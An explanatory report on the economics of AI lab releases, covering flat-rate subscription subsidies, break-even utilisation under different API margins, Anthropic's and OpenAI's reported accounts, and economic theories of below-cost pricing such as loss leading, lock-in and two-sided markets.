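# How below-cost pricing and leaderboard rank shape AI model releases

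## How AI labs sell models and decide what to release

An AI lab is a company that trains large AI models and sells access to them. OpenAI does this with ChatGPT, Anthropic with Claude and Google with Gemini. All three release new models several times a year. Each time, the lab makes a release decision, which covers exactly what it releases, which customers get it and when.

Two commercial pressures affect which models AI labs release. Labs sell subscriptions at a flat monthly price, and the heaviest users can cost more to serve than they pay. Labs also compete for places on public leaderboards, which rank models from different labs by their scores on the same test. The best known, Arena, bases its scores on votes from users, who compare two answers to their request and choose the better one without knowing which model wrote which. A shortage of computing power makes both pressures worse,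 because no lab can give everyone unlimited use of its largest model.

Critics fear that below-cost pricing and competition for leaderboard rank push models out before anyone has tested them properly. The labs answer that they have delayed or withheld models to their own disadvantage. Assessing these claims requires some knowledge of how the business works.

### The four parts of a release decision

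A lab decides whether to release a model at all, which capabilities and safeguards to include, who gets access, and when.

After training a model, a lab can keep it for its own staff or drop it instead of releasing it. The leading labs publish safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards a model needs before release, so a failed test can stop a release. A lab may also hold back a model that works well because it costs more to run than customers will pay.

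A lab can still adjust a model's capabilities and safeguards after its initial training. It can release the same model with or without web browsing, and at ordinary speed or at a faster speed for a higher price. It can also train the model to refuse dangerous requests and filter what users type. These choices matter commercially too, because a strict filter annoys some paying customers and faster service uses more chips.

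Labs restrict access to a model by price or by requiring approval, and the method a lab uses is a clue to its motive. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Pro, a chat option that runs on its GPT-6 Astra model, to business customers and to individuals who pay at least $100 a month. Subscribers on the $20 plan don't get GPT-6 Pro, but they can use Astra in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The cost of running Astra can explain this restriction, but fear of what the model might do can't, because $20 subscribers have access to it too.

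Some AI models aren't available to everyone willing to pay for them. OpenAI limits GPT-Rosalind Research, a life sciences model, to research it has approved. Anthropic lists Claude Mythos 5.1 as having "limited availability", although it has the same input price as Claude Fable 5.1, which has no such label.

A model often has several release dates, because a lab can open it to one group months before another. Releasing earlier leaves less time for testing, but if the lab waits, some customers will switch to a rival's newer model.

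### From a prompt to a computing bill

When someone asks Claude to summarise a research paper, the software first splits the text into tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a research paper at about 125,000. The model processes all of these on specialised chips, then writes its answer one token at a time, with a new round of computing for each. Running a trained model in this way is called inference. Output is more expensive than input because the model can read many tokens at once but has to write them in sequence. Anthropic's current models cost five times as much per token written as per token read.

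Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so summarizing the paper would cost 50 cents for the input and 2 cents for a thousand-token summary. The same request would cost $1.04 with Fable 5.2, the most capable model on general sale, and 6.5 cents with Haiku 5.5, the cheapest. That is a sixteenfold difference in price, and if costs are roughly in line with prices, a lab that makes its best model the default takes on far higher costs.

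Follow-up questions add to the cost because, without stored text, the model would have to reread the whole paper for each one. Labs therefore store the processed text for a while, which is called prompt caching. With Opus 5.5, the first reading then costs 62.5 cents instead of 50, and each later reading within five minutes costs 2.5 cents.

Usage grows fastest when a model works as an agent, taking many steps on its own and rereading its history each time. In Anthropic's worked example, an hour of coding with Opus 5.5 costs 58 cents. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, added up 30 days of work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and got about $1,200 at per-token prices, equivalent to well over a thousand of those example hours. He was paying $100 a month for it. The $1,200 is a retail value, not Anthropic's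 cost, but it explains why labs watch their heaviest subscribers.

Training is the other large cost, and it does not grow with use. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide a lab's costs into a large fixed cost for the initial training, a smaller fixed cost for adapting the model to particular uses, and a low variable cost for running it. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing power that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. A lab pays for training before the model has any customers, so every lab has a reason to spread that cost over as many users as it can.

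Each inference request costs little, but the total cost is very large. According to a SpaceX stock-market filing cited by Willison, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for computing capacity. Anthropic said the deal would let it raise customers' usage limits, so Willison infers that the capacity is for inference rather than training. One week of that contract costs about twice the estimated cost of training Gemini Ultra. The comparison is loose because training has also become much more expensive since 2023, but it shows that inference costs are large enough to matter when a lab decides how widely to offer a model.

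### Free use, flat plans, tokens and contracts

Labs sell access in four main ways. Free access attracts the most users but brings in no direct payment. OpenAI said it would test advertisements in ChatGPT's free plan and in Go, its cheapest paid plan, to help keep both affordable. IntuitionLabs' *ChatGPT Plans 2026* lists Go at $8 a month.

AI labs also sell flat monthly plans. More expensive plans allow more usage and often include better models. The figures for Anthropic and Google are below. The price of Claude Ultra comes from the software vendor Runbear, and the plan contents come from Anthropic and from Google's *Get more out of Gemini*.

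| Plan | Monthly price | Usage allowance | Strongest model in the chat app | Source for price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Free | $0 | Limited | Sonnet | Anthropic |
| Claude Pro | $20 | Base level | Opus; Fable only with paid credits | Anthropic |
| Claude Max | $100 | 5 times Pro | Fable, for up to half the weekly limit | Anthropic |
| Claude Ultra | $200 | 10 times Pro per week | Fable, for up to half the weekly limit | Runbear |
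| Google AI Plus | $4.99 | 2 times Free | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google |
| Google AI Pro | $19.99 | 4 times Free | Gemini 4 Neon | Google |
| Google AI Ultra | $99.99 | 5 times AI Pro | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google |
| Google AI Ultra | $199.99 | 20 times AI Pro | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google |

Anthropic's weekly allowances rise in proportion to its prices. Google's most expensive plan costs ten times as much as AI Pro but allows twenty times the usage, so the people who can use the most computing power get the discount.

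OpenAI's prices follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?* lists the standard plan at $20 a month, and *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists three more expensive plans at $100, $200 and $500. In September 2026 OpenAI told some subscribers to the $200 plan that their allowance for coding and other agent work would shrink. It later cancelled the cut and doubled the allowance of those who had been on a lower one, and the price stayed at $200 throughout. Because a lab sets how much use a flat price buys, it can make its product cheaper or more expensive by changing the allowance alone. The number of messages Google allows varies with the complexity of the prompt, the features in use and the length of the chat.

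Developers and companies that build AI into their own products use an API, which lets their software send requests to the model, and they normally pay per token. ChatGPT subscriptions don't cover API use. Competition is visible in the labs' price lists. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same as Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2. In the next tier down, GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both cost $2 and $10. Prices have also fallen. Claude Opus 4 costs $15 and $75, while its successor, Opus 5.5, costs $4 and $20.

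The list price doesn't fully determine what customers pay. Anthropic halves it for customers who can wait for answers and doubles it for those who want them faster, and OpenAI's fastest service for GPT-6.2 Astra costs three times the standard rate. A lab can also alter the effective price by changing how it splits text into tokens. Willison estimated that Opus 4.7 cost about 1.4 times as much as Opus 4.6 after accounting for its new tokenization.

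Large organisations sign contracts that usually last a year. Google's Gemini Enterprise starts at $30 per seat per month. Anthropic charges a seat fee that includes no usage and bills all tokens separately at API rates. According to Willison, Anthropic's enterprise seats used to include enough usage for a typical workday, until the company moved to per-token billing in November 2025. OpenAI moved its existing enterprise customers to token-based prices in April 2026. As a result, the risk that customers use more than they pay for has shifted largely to the flat-rate plans for individuals and small teams.

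### What "below cost" means

Whether such a plan loses money depends on which costs one counts. A lab's marginal cost is the cost of serving one more request, which includes inference but not training. A price can therefore cover the marginal cost of every request and still never recover the cost of training the model. Korinek and Vipra reported in 2024 that many observers thought prices barely covered variable costs. They also warned that it is hard to tell whether a price is below cost in a young industry with high fixed costs and uncertain demand.

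Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. A café that sells a coffee for $4 and spends $1 on beans, milk and a cup has a gross margin of 75%, before rent. In March 2026, Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* put Anthropic's margin at -94% for 2024 and about +40% for 2025. If these are gross margins, Anthropic spent $1.94 serving customers for each dollar of revenue in 2024 and about 60 cents in 2025. A company with a positive average margin can still lose money on some plans, and Axios counts low-cost subscriptions among the most heavily subsidised.

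Selling at a loss can be ordinary business. A supermarket may sell roast chickens below cost as a loss leader, because people who come in for the chicken buy other things too. Predatory pricing aims to drive out competitors. For example, a bus company runs a route below cost until its only rival gives up, then raises fares above their old level. The scheme makes sense only if the higher fares earn back the early losses, which is called recoupment. A cheap AI subscription could be a loss leader or predatory pricing, or it could be neither if the lab simply expects its costs to fall.

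### Telling commercial motives from safety motives

Release dates alone are weak evidence that price or rank, rather than readiness or safety, decided a release. Korinek and Vipra observe that OpenAI repeatedly updated its models shortly after a competitor had taken first place on the ranking now called Arena, which does look like a contest for rank. A long run of quick updates would be hard to attribute to luck, but the paper gives a date for only one example, after Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, took first place in early August 2024. A single quick update could be chance, because OpenAI had made seven updates in a little under 20 months. Even if they fell at random, one would arrive within a month after any given day about three times in ten.

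It is hard to tell which motive led a lab to release a model, because the motives usually favor the same decision. A model that tops a ranking is often finished, and a lab wants to sell a finished model. Cases where the motives conflict are more informative, such as when a model would take first place but has failed a safety test, or has passed every test but costs too much to offer on a $20 plan. Internal records would help most, especially any showing that a lab moved a launch date after a rival's announcement or ended a test early to meet a launch date. Holding back a model that the lab could have sold at a profit is good evidence that safety influenced the decision, but the evidence is much weaker if the lab also lacked the chips to run it.

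## What a flat-rate subscription costs the lab

The labs don't publish how many subscribers cost more to serve than they pay, so outsiders estimate the cost of subscriptions either by measuring how much use a plan allows and guessing what that use costs to serve, or by working backwards from the labs' accounts.

### How much a subscriber can use

The best-known measurements come from SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm. In June 2026 it bought OpenAI's and Anthropic's subscriptions, ran long coding and agent tasks on them until it hit the weekly limits, and calculated what the same use would have cost through the API. TechSpot reported that a $200 Claude plan allowed roughly $8,000 of use a month, or 40 times its price, and a $200 ChatGPT plan as much as $14,000, or 70 times. The usual rule of thumb had been about $2,000, according to Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'*.

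Both figures, like Willison's $1,200, are what the tokens would cost at API prices, not what the lab spends to serve them. API prices include the lab's profit margin, so serving $8,000 worth of tokens costs Anthropic less than $8,000, and possibly much less. The figures also assume maximum use, and few people write software around the clock.

### The break-even point

Suppose a plan costs P a month, and using its whole allowance would cost V at API prices. A subscriber who uses a share u of the allowance, which is the plan's utilisation, receives tokens worth uV. If the lab's gross margin on API sales is m, those tokens cost the lab uV(1 − m). The subscriber breaks even for the lab when that cost equals the price, which gives

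u* = P / (V(1 − m))

In June the labs labelled their $200 plans "20x", meaning 20 times the usage of the $20 plan, so the $20 plan's usage ceiling is about $400 at Anthropic and $700 at OpenAI. If the margin is 75%, a fully used $20 plan costs Anthropic $100 to serve and breaks even at 20% utilisation. OpenAI's costs $175 and breaks even at 11.4%. TechSpot reports the same two percentages and attributes them to SemiAnalysis, which therefore seems to have assumed a margin of about 75%. The $200 plans cost ten times as much but allow twenty times the usage, so they break even at half the utilisation, 10% at Anthropic and 5.7% at OpenAI.

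Nobody outside the labs knows the true margin, and the answer changes a lot with it.

| API gross margin | Claude, $20 | Claude, $200 | ChatGPT, $20 | ChatGPT, $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| 40% | 8.3% | 4.2% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| 60% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| 75% | 20% | 10% | 11.4% | 5.7% |
| 90% | 50% | 25% | 28.6% | 14.3% |

The break-even point is six times higher at a 90% margin than at a 40% margin, which is roughly what Axios reported for Anthropic's whole business in 2025. So people who accept all of SemiAnalysis's measurements can still disagree about whether the typical subscriber loses the lab money.

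The 0% row is a pessimistic guess, but it also fits a lab that is short of chips and has API customers waiting. Each token that lab gives a subscriber is one it could have sold at full price, so it gives up the API price, whatever the token cost to produce. If the chips would otherwise sit idle, the lab gives up close to nothing. The cost of serving the same subscriber can therefore be high on a busy weekday afternoon and close to zero at night.

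OpenAI's lower break-even percentage doesn't imply a thinner margin than Anthropic's, although TechSpot read it that way. In dollars of API-equivalent use, a plan breaks even at P / (1 − m), which doesn't depend on the ceiling V. With a 75% margin, either lab starts losing money on a $20 subscriber after $80 of use and on a $200 subscriber after $800. OpenAI's higher ceiling let subscribers go further past that point, which matters only if many did.

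### Light users pay for heavy ones

The cost of serving tokens rises in proportion to use, so whether a plan makes or loses money depends on its subscribers' average utilisation. On the $200 Claude plan, assuming a 75% margin, a subscriber who uses the full allowance costs Anthropic $2,000, a loss of $1,800. A subscriber who uses 2% of it costs $40 and leaves $160, so it takes about eleven of these light users to cover the loss on one heavy user.

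Flat-rate AI subscriptions, like gym memberships, work only while most customers use a small part of what they pay for, but AI customers can automate their use. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* makes this point about Anthropic's old business plans, which charged $40 or $200 per user. Companies connected those accounts to scripts and automated tools that use far more than a person can. The data scientist Max Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, estimates that rereading stored text makes up 96% to 99% of a coding agent's token expenditure.

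In July 2025, Anthropic said that some customers were running Claude Code "continuously in the background, 24/7", and that one had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model on a $200 plan (quoted in Willison, 2025). It responded with weekly limits, which it expected to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Without such a limit, V has no maximum, so the lab's possible loss has none either.

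A subscriber can use far less than that and still cost the lab more than the plan brings in. Simon Willison's coding in one month on a $100 plan was worth about $1,200 at API prices, around 60% of what the plan allowed by SemiAnalysis's measure. If Anthropic's margin on API prices were 75%, his usage would have cost the company $300.

Flat prices also tend to attract the people who cost the most. A $200 plan makes little sense for someone who expects to use $30 worth of tokens a month, but a lot of sense for someone who expects to use $1,200 worth. If the lab raises the price to cover its heavy users, the lightest users are the most likely to leave, which raises average use again. Economists call this adverse selection. The effect is limited because many people will pay extra for a predictable bill or just want the chat app, but it should be strongest in the expensive plans that developers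 buy.

Under per-token pricing, the heaviest users bring in the most revenue. SemiAnalysis estimates that the top 10% of customers by usage provide most API revenue. A lab therefore has good reason to want its heaviest subscribers to move to the API.

### What changed by October

*Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026) describes a second round of SemiAnalysis tests, which used a better method and covered plans from nine companies. In June, the firm had filled plans with coding tasks, a method that gives a single total for one mixture of work. This time it measured each kind of token separately: new input, text that the lab stores for reuse, stored text that the model rereads, and output.

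Subscribers see one usage meter for a five-hour period and another for seven days, each running from 0% to 100%, but no token prices. SemiAnalysis repeatedly sent prompts designed to use one kind of token and as little as possible of the others, and watched how far the meter moved. If a million output tokens moved it by 2%, for example, the whole allowance would be 50 million. With a rate for each kind, the firm could calculate what a plan is worth for any mix of tokens.

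It found that the labs' meters weigh tokens in different proportions from their price lists. A plan can therefore be worth more with one model than with another, or more for long agent sessions than for short questions. Megalaa and colleagues conclude that no plan has a single dollar value. Their conclusion is also a fair criticism of the firm's own June headline.

The October results reversed the ranking of the two labs for everyday models. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Subscription Value Gap* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's plans offered about five times as much API-equivalent value with Opus 5.5 as OpenAI's did with GPT-6.1 Sol, and that Anthropic was still ahead when SemiAnalysis counted tokens instead of dollars. The two labs were close for their largest models. OpenAI's $200 plan bought about $2,897 worth of GPT-6 Astra, while Anthropic's bought about $2,485 worth of Claude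 Fable 5.1 before reaching the cap on that model, which is half the plan's allowance.

Only part of the 80% drop from $14,000 to $2,897 was a real cut in OpenAI's subsidy. OpenAI had just halved the tokens in its $200 plan for new subscribers, but the two tests also used different models and methods, and prices had changed. When OpenAI lowered the API price of Sol and left the token limits alone, the dollar value of the plan fell although subscribers could use as much as before. The lab's cost of serving the plan, V(1 − m), also stayed the same, because the fall in m offset the fall in V.

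Measurements of this sort go out of date within weeks. OpenAI has since reversed the cut to its $200 plan. If SemiAnalysis compared the labs using the lower limit, Anthropic's fivefold lead at that price would now be about two and a half times, assuming nothing else has changed.

Even on the lower October figures, the labs could lose a lot of money on heavy users. At a 75% margin, a subscriber who used the whole $200 plan on Astra would cost OpenAI about $724, and the plan would break even at 28% utilisation. A subscriber who used up the Fable allowance would cost Anthropic about $621 and still have half the plan left for other models.

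### What Anthropic's accounts add

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published an S-1, the prospectus that a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public. An update on November 2 added third-quarter figures. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives the exact revenue and operating results, meaning what remains after the costs of running the business, including research.

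| 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.73 billion | −$1.67 billion | about $1.40 |
| April to June | $11.56 billion | +$0.97 billion | $2.08 |
| July to September | $16.96 billion | −$0.57 billion | about $2.04 or less |

Compute here includes training and research as well as serving customers. The second-quarter ratio comes from Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). The first-quarter row is the half-year total minus the second quarter, using the $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The last ratio is an upper bound because MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure made up more than half of the $34.5 billion Anthropic spent in nine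 months.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1*, calculates that Anthropic's compute spending fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, its only profitable quarter of the last seven. The company blames its third-quarter loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, for much more than it pays under long contracts, and on a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that its adjusted margin, which excludes donations and share-based pay, still fell from 19% to 15%. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million.

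These accounts narrow down the margin. If all of the $8.945 billion in the first half had gone on serving customers, the gross margin would have been 45%, before any other direct costs. Some of it went on training, so the true margin should be higher. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving customers at only $2.4 billion, for a margin of 85%. But Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for computing and infrastructure in research, and the two figures together exceed EconoTimes' total by more than $3 billion, so at least one of the figures must cover something else. A margin of 45% to 85% would put the break-even point of June's $200 Claude plan between about 5% and 17%. SemiAnalysis's apparent 75% is within the margin range, though that range covers all of Anthropic's sales, not just the API.

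Whether subscriptions lose money on average may depend on their share of revenue. SemiAnalysis says they bring in 10% of Anthropic's revenue and can use over 40% of its inference computing. If so, a dollar of subscription revenue uses about six times as much computing as a dollar from the API. With a 75% API margin, serving that subscription dollar costs $1.50. Kahn reports, however, that about 80% of first-half revenue came from companies that pay by usage, which leaves up to 20% for subscriptions. At 20% of revenue and the same share of computing, a subscription dollar costs only about 67 cents to serve. Both calculations ignore free users. The plans could plausibly be losing a great deal or making a modest profit, and Anthropic's published totals aren't enough to tell which.

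### OpenAI's losses and the argument over the subsidy

OpenAI's losses are much larger. It spent about $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of about $13 billion, according to leaked accounts reported by Tech Jack Solutions. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue reached $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Subscriptions make up a larger share of revenue at OpenAI than at Anthropic, and OpenAI also has many free users. But its spending also includes training and research, so the loss can't all be attributed to cheap plans.

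Critics think the subsidy is larger than SemiAnalysis's break-even points suggest. DSHR's Blog (2026), which draws on the work of the AI critic Ed Zitron, cites estimates that the labs typically spend $8 to $14 to earn $1 of revenue. A very heavy subscriber could cost that much. At a 75% margin, someone who used 80% of a $200 plan in June would have cost Anthropic $8, or OpenAI $14, for each dollar paid. But the estimates can't be true of Anthropic as a whole, because its total operating expenses in the third quarter were $1.03 per dollar of revenue.

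The critics have a better argument about which costs to count. Break-even calculations leave out training, but a lab that stopped training new models would soon lose subscribers to one that hadn't, so part of the training bill is a cost of keeping existing customers. The calculations also tend to assume that the cost of computing is steady, but Anthropic has just had to rent $5 billion of it at a premium.

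In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic profitable, citing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. The company had an operating loss of $693 million in the same six months. Cash flow can be positive despite an operating loss because some expenses, such as paying staff in shares, use no cash. A stronger reason to think that API sales make money is that Anthropic nearly broke even while also paying for training, research and staff. Usage fees made up four-fifths of its revenue, so it could hardly have come that close if it were losing money on every token.

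OpenAI's discounts are also consistent with Anthropic having a wide margin. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic’s Margin, OpenAI’s Opportunity*, describes OpenAI using deep discounts to win business from Anthropic customers such as Replit and Rippling. But OpenAI may be losing money on these sales, so the discounts are weak evidence of what a token costs to produce.

### Cheaper tokens, larger bills

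All these estimates apply to a technology whose price is falling quickly. The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Some prices have fallen faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science, for example, fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

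List prices have come down too. Woolf records that OpenAI launched its small Luna model in June 2026 at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, and cut both prices by 80% within five weeks. Its larger Sol models went from $5 and $30 in June to $2 and $10 in September. Woolf attributes the cuts partly to competition, including from cheap Chinese models that anyone can download and run. Lower costs also played a part, since Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 takes less computing to serve than Opus 5. A model that costs less to run lowers the lab's cost for every subscription that includes it, while a price cut that comes out of the lab's margin saves the lab nothing and makes the subscription look less generous by comparison.

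At these rates, subscriptions should become profitable by themselves if subscribers keep using the same models for the same work. If a plan's price and token limits stayed the same while the cost per token halved, a subscriber could use twice as many tokens before the lab lost money. But Epoch's figure describes the cost of doing last year's work, and most people who pay for AI want this year's model, which can cost more per token than the one it replaces. They also give it longer tasks. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* reports that token use has grown faster than the cost per token has fallen. Woolf cites data from Vercel, a company that passes developers' requests to many models, in which the average cost per token fell to 43% of its April 2026 level while total spending rose. Customers must therefore have used more than 2.3 times as many tokens.

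Companies that pay by the token pay more as their staff use more. A technology executive at a US finance company of about 2,000 people told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that a plan to limit spending to around $100 per user was failing as use grew. A software company of similar size cut its AI costs by 30% by changing the default model for its staff. A flat-rate subscriber has much less reason to switch to a cheaper model. A smaller model makes the allowance last longer, but subscribers who never reach the limit save nothing by choosing one, and the lab pays the extra cost when they use a larger one.

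## Why a lab sells access below cost

A lab can't make up its losses on heavy subscribers by signing up more of them, because each one adds to the loss. Cutting token prices doesn't quickly pay for itself either. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one interface. It compares companies that run the same freely downloadable model at different prices, and estimates that use rises by about 1.1% for each 1% cut in price. At that rate, a 10% cut raises revenue by only about 1%, and the seller has to process about 12% more tokens to earn it. Demand for AI as a whole should respond less, since some of the extra use comes from customers switching between sellers of the same model.

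A lab that sells below cost therefore needs to benefit in some other way. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* interprets the labs' flat rate per token as a sign that they put adoption and growth ahead of short-term profit, and cites fast-falling API prices as support. Falling prices are weak evidence of that priority, because costs were falling too. Economists have four better-developed explanations of why a company would sell at a loss, and they fit AI labs to different degrees.

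### A cheap plan that sells an expensive one

A loss leader often works as an advertisement, because shoppers who don't know every price go where they have seen a low one. *Loss Leading as an Exploitative Practice* (Chen and Rey, 2011) showed that selling at a loss can be profitable even when shoppers know all the prices. In the paper's example, a large store is the only seller of product A, which costs it nothing and shoppers value at 10. It also sells product B, which costs it 4 and shoppers value at 6, but small shops nearby sell B for 2. Half of the shoppers are busy and would pay 4 to avoid each shop visit. The other half don't mind visiting two shops.

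Busy shoppers will pay the large store up to 12 for both products. If it charges 8 for A and 4 for B, it makes 8 on each busy shopper and 8 on each of the others, who buy only A there. If it instead charges 10 for A and 2 for B, busy shoppers still pay 12, but the others pay 10 for A. The store's average profit per shopper rises from 8 to 9, although it sells B at half its cost.

Chen and Rey think the same reasoning applies outside retail when a company has market power over one product, faces tough competition in another, and has customers who benefit to different degrees from using a single supplier. AI labs face tough competition for subscribers, but they have limited market power over their more profitable product, which is access for companies at API prices. Anthropic and OpenAI charge the same for their flagship models, and OpenAI offers discounts to win Anthropic's customers. *Competitive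 cross‐subsidization* (Chen and Rey, 2019) fits AI labs better. In its model, rival firms with different strengths compete for the same one-stop shoppers until the price of the whole basket falls to cost, and each firm uses profits from its strong products to subsidise its weak ones. A ban on below-cost pricing helps consumers in the 2011 model, but in the 2019 model it raises firms' profits at the expense of one-stop shoppers.

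An AI lab can use a cheap personal plan as a loss leader for expensive contracts with employers. A supermarket shopper buys the loss leader and the profitable goods together, but the lab sells the plan to an employee and the contract to an employer, so it relies on the employee's habits to bring in the employer. For example, a developer gets used to Claude Code on a personal plan and asks for it at work, and the company then pays by the token.

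Willison's $1,200 of monthly use on a $100 plan gives an idea of what that could be worth. At a 75% API margin, a subscriber like him costs the lab $2,400 a year more than he pays. If an employer paid API prices for the same work, the lab would make $10,800 a year, so it would recover a year's losses within the following year if 22% of such subscribers led to a contract of that size. At a 40% margin, the lab would lose $7,440 a year on each subscriber and make only $5,760 a year on each contract, so a year of contracts wouldn't cover the loss even if every subscriber led to one.

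These sums should count only contracts that the employer wouldn't have signed anyway, and nobody has published that number. Axios reported, citing the expense-management company Ramp, that 28% of corporate spending on OpenAI's chat products in February 2026 went through personal plans. This confirms that personal plans reach the workplace, but it also means that some companies were buying the loss leader instead of the profitable product.

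The labs' pricing in spring 2026 was consistent with loss leading. In April, OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 at twice the API price of GPT-5.4. Enterprise customers now paid the API price too, while individuals kept their cheap plans. Willison took this as a sign that the labs had found a product companies would pay a lot for. Large API price cuts that summer reduced what a lab can expect to earn from each employer it wins through loss leading.

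### A loss now for a margin later

A lab can also recover its losses on cheap plans if the same customers stay and later pay more. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) sets out the standard model, in which two identical firms compete for one customer over two periods. The customer loses s, in money or trouble, by switching firms. Serving the customer costs c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second.

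Let c₁ and c₂ be the cost of providing the service in each period, and s the customer's cost of switching suppliers. In the second period, the existing supplier can charge just under c₂ + s, because switching to a rival that charges c₂ would cost the customer c₂ + s in total. Both firms know this in advance, so they compete for the customer in the first period until the price falls to c₁ − s. If the service costs $30 to provide in each period and switching costs $12, the customer pays $18 and then $42, for a total of $60, which equals the cost of providing the service for both periods. In this model, the early loss isn't predatory, and the later high price earns the firm no extra profit overall because it only makes up for the first-period discount.

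Real customers may leave even if the price stays the same. Suppose a lab sells the first year of a subscription at a loss, earns a margin of m in every later year, and keeps a share q of its customers from each year to the next. Ignoring interest, the largest first-year loss worth accepting is

m × q / (1 − q)

A subsidy that makes sense for a product people keep for years can be far too large for one they try for a few months. If a lab earns a margin of $120 a year per customer, it can afford to lose $480 on each new customer when 80% stay each year, $120 when half stay, and $51 when 30% stay.

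Farrell and Klemperer distinguish between the effort of learning a new product and switching costs that recur with every switch, such as returning rented equipment. Much of the difficulty of changing AI coding tools is learning the new one. Someone who has learned both Claude Code and Codex can switch between them easily, so this kind of lock-in weakens as more people try a second lab's product. Stored conversations and software built around one model are harder to move to another.

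A firm also struggles to charge loyal customers more when new ones see the same price. It has to compromise between profiting from existing customers and attracting new ones, and Farrell and Klemperer find that the compromise often lets smaller rivals grow. This applies to consumer AI plans because their prices are public. In March 2026, Axios compared the labs to Uber and Amazon, which built their customer bases on low prices and eventually had to charge enough to cover their costs. But in June, PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026) reported that Google had cut its AI Plus plan from $7.99 to $4.99 a month, that OpenAI was considering large reductions, and that Meta had launched its first paid plans, starting at $7.99.

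Labs negotiate large business contracts individually, so they can more easily offer a bargain first and charge more later. Big customers get a discount for committing to spend millions of dollars a year. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reported that Anthropic is strict about discounts once a customer has used all the tokens it bought. Parekh, who summarises the report, adds that the customer must then negotiate a new agreement or pay higher prices. Most customers would pay if they were locked in, but the information came from managers at three software firms that buy from both labs, and OpenAI responded by being more flexible. According to Parekh, OpenAI's discounts have already won it the coding work of the software company Rippling, and it has also offered them to DataCamp and a US bank. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that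 switching costs for large buyers are too low to support a plan to raise prices later.

### Charging one group to serve another

Newspapers can sell for less than they cost to produce because advertisers pay to reach the readers. *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2002) analysed businesses like this, which connect two groups and can charge each a different price. Console makers treated players as the loss leader and earned their money from game developers. Operating system makers did the reverse, supporting developers and charging users.

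In their model, the number of transactions depends on demand from one group multiplied by demand from the other, so a platform that loses half its users also loses half its business with advertisers. A lab can therefore earn more by giving answers away than by charging for them. Suppose it costs a lab 2 cents to answer a question, and an advertiser pays 3 cents to appear next to the answer. If the chatbot is free and people ask 100 questions, the lab makes a profit of $1. If it charges 2 cents per question and people ask only 30, it makes 3 cents on each, or 90 cents in total.

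Advertising is a plausible explanation for the free plan and for ChatGPT Go, where OpenAI said it would test ads. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026 but only 50 million paying consumer subscribers, according to Willison. The other 94% or so would bring in revenue only if someone else paid for them. Advertising doesn't explain why a $200 plan allows so much use by people who run coding agents overnight, when nobody is looking at the screen. The comparison with game consoles also doesn't work well for developers who use the API. Game developers need people to own the console, but a company that builds its own software on Claude gains little from other people's Claude subscriptions. The comparison would fit better if developers paid to sell their products inside the chatbot.

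Rochet and Tirole also considered multihoming, in which people use several platforms at once. If most American Express cardholders also carry a Visa card, a shop can refuse American Express, which charges higher fees, and lose few sales. Similarly, an advertiser could reach people who use three chatbots by advertising on whichever one charges least. The more users multihome, the less a lab can earn from showing them ads, and the smaller the subsidy it can afford to give them.

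### Learning from use

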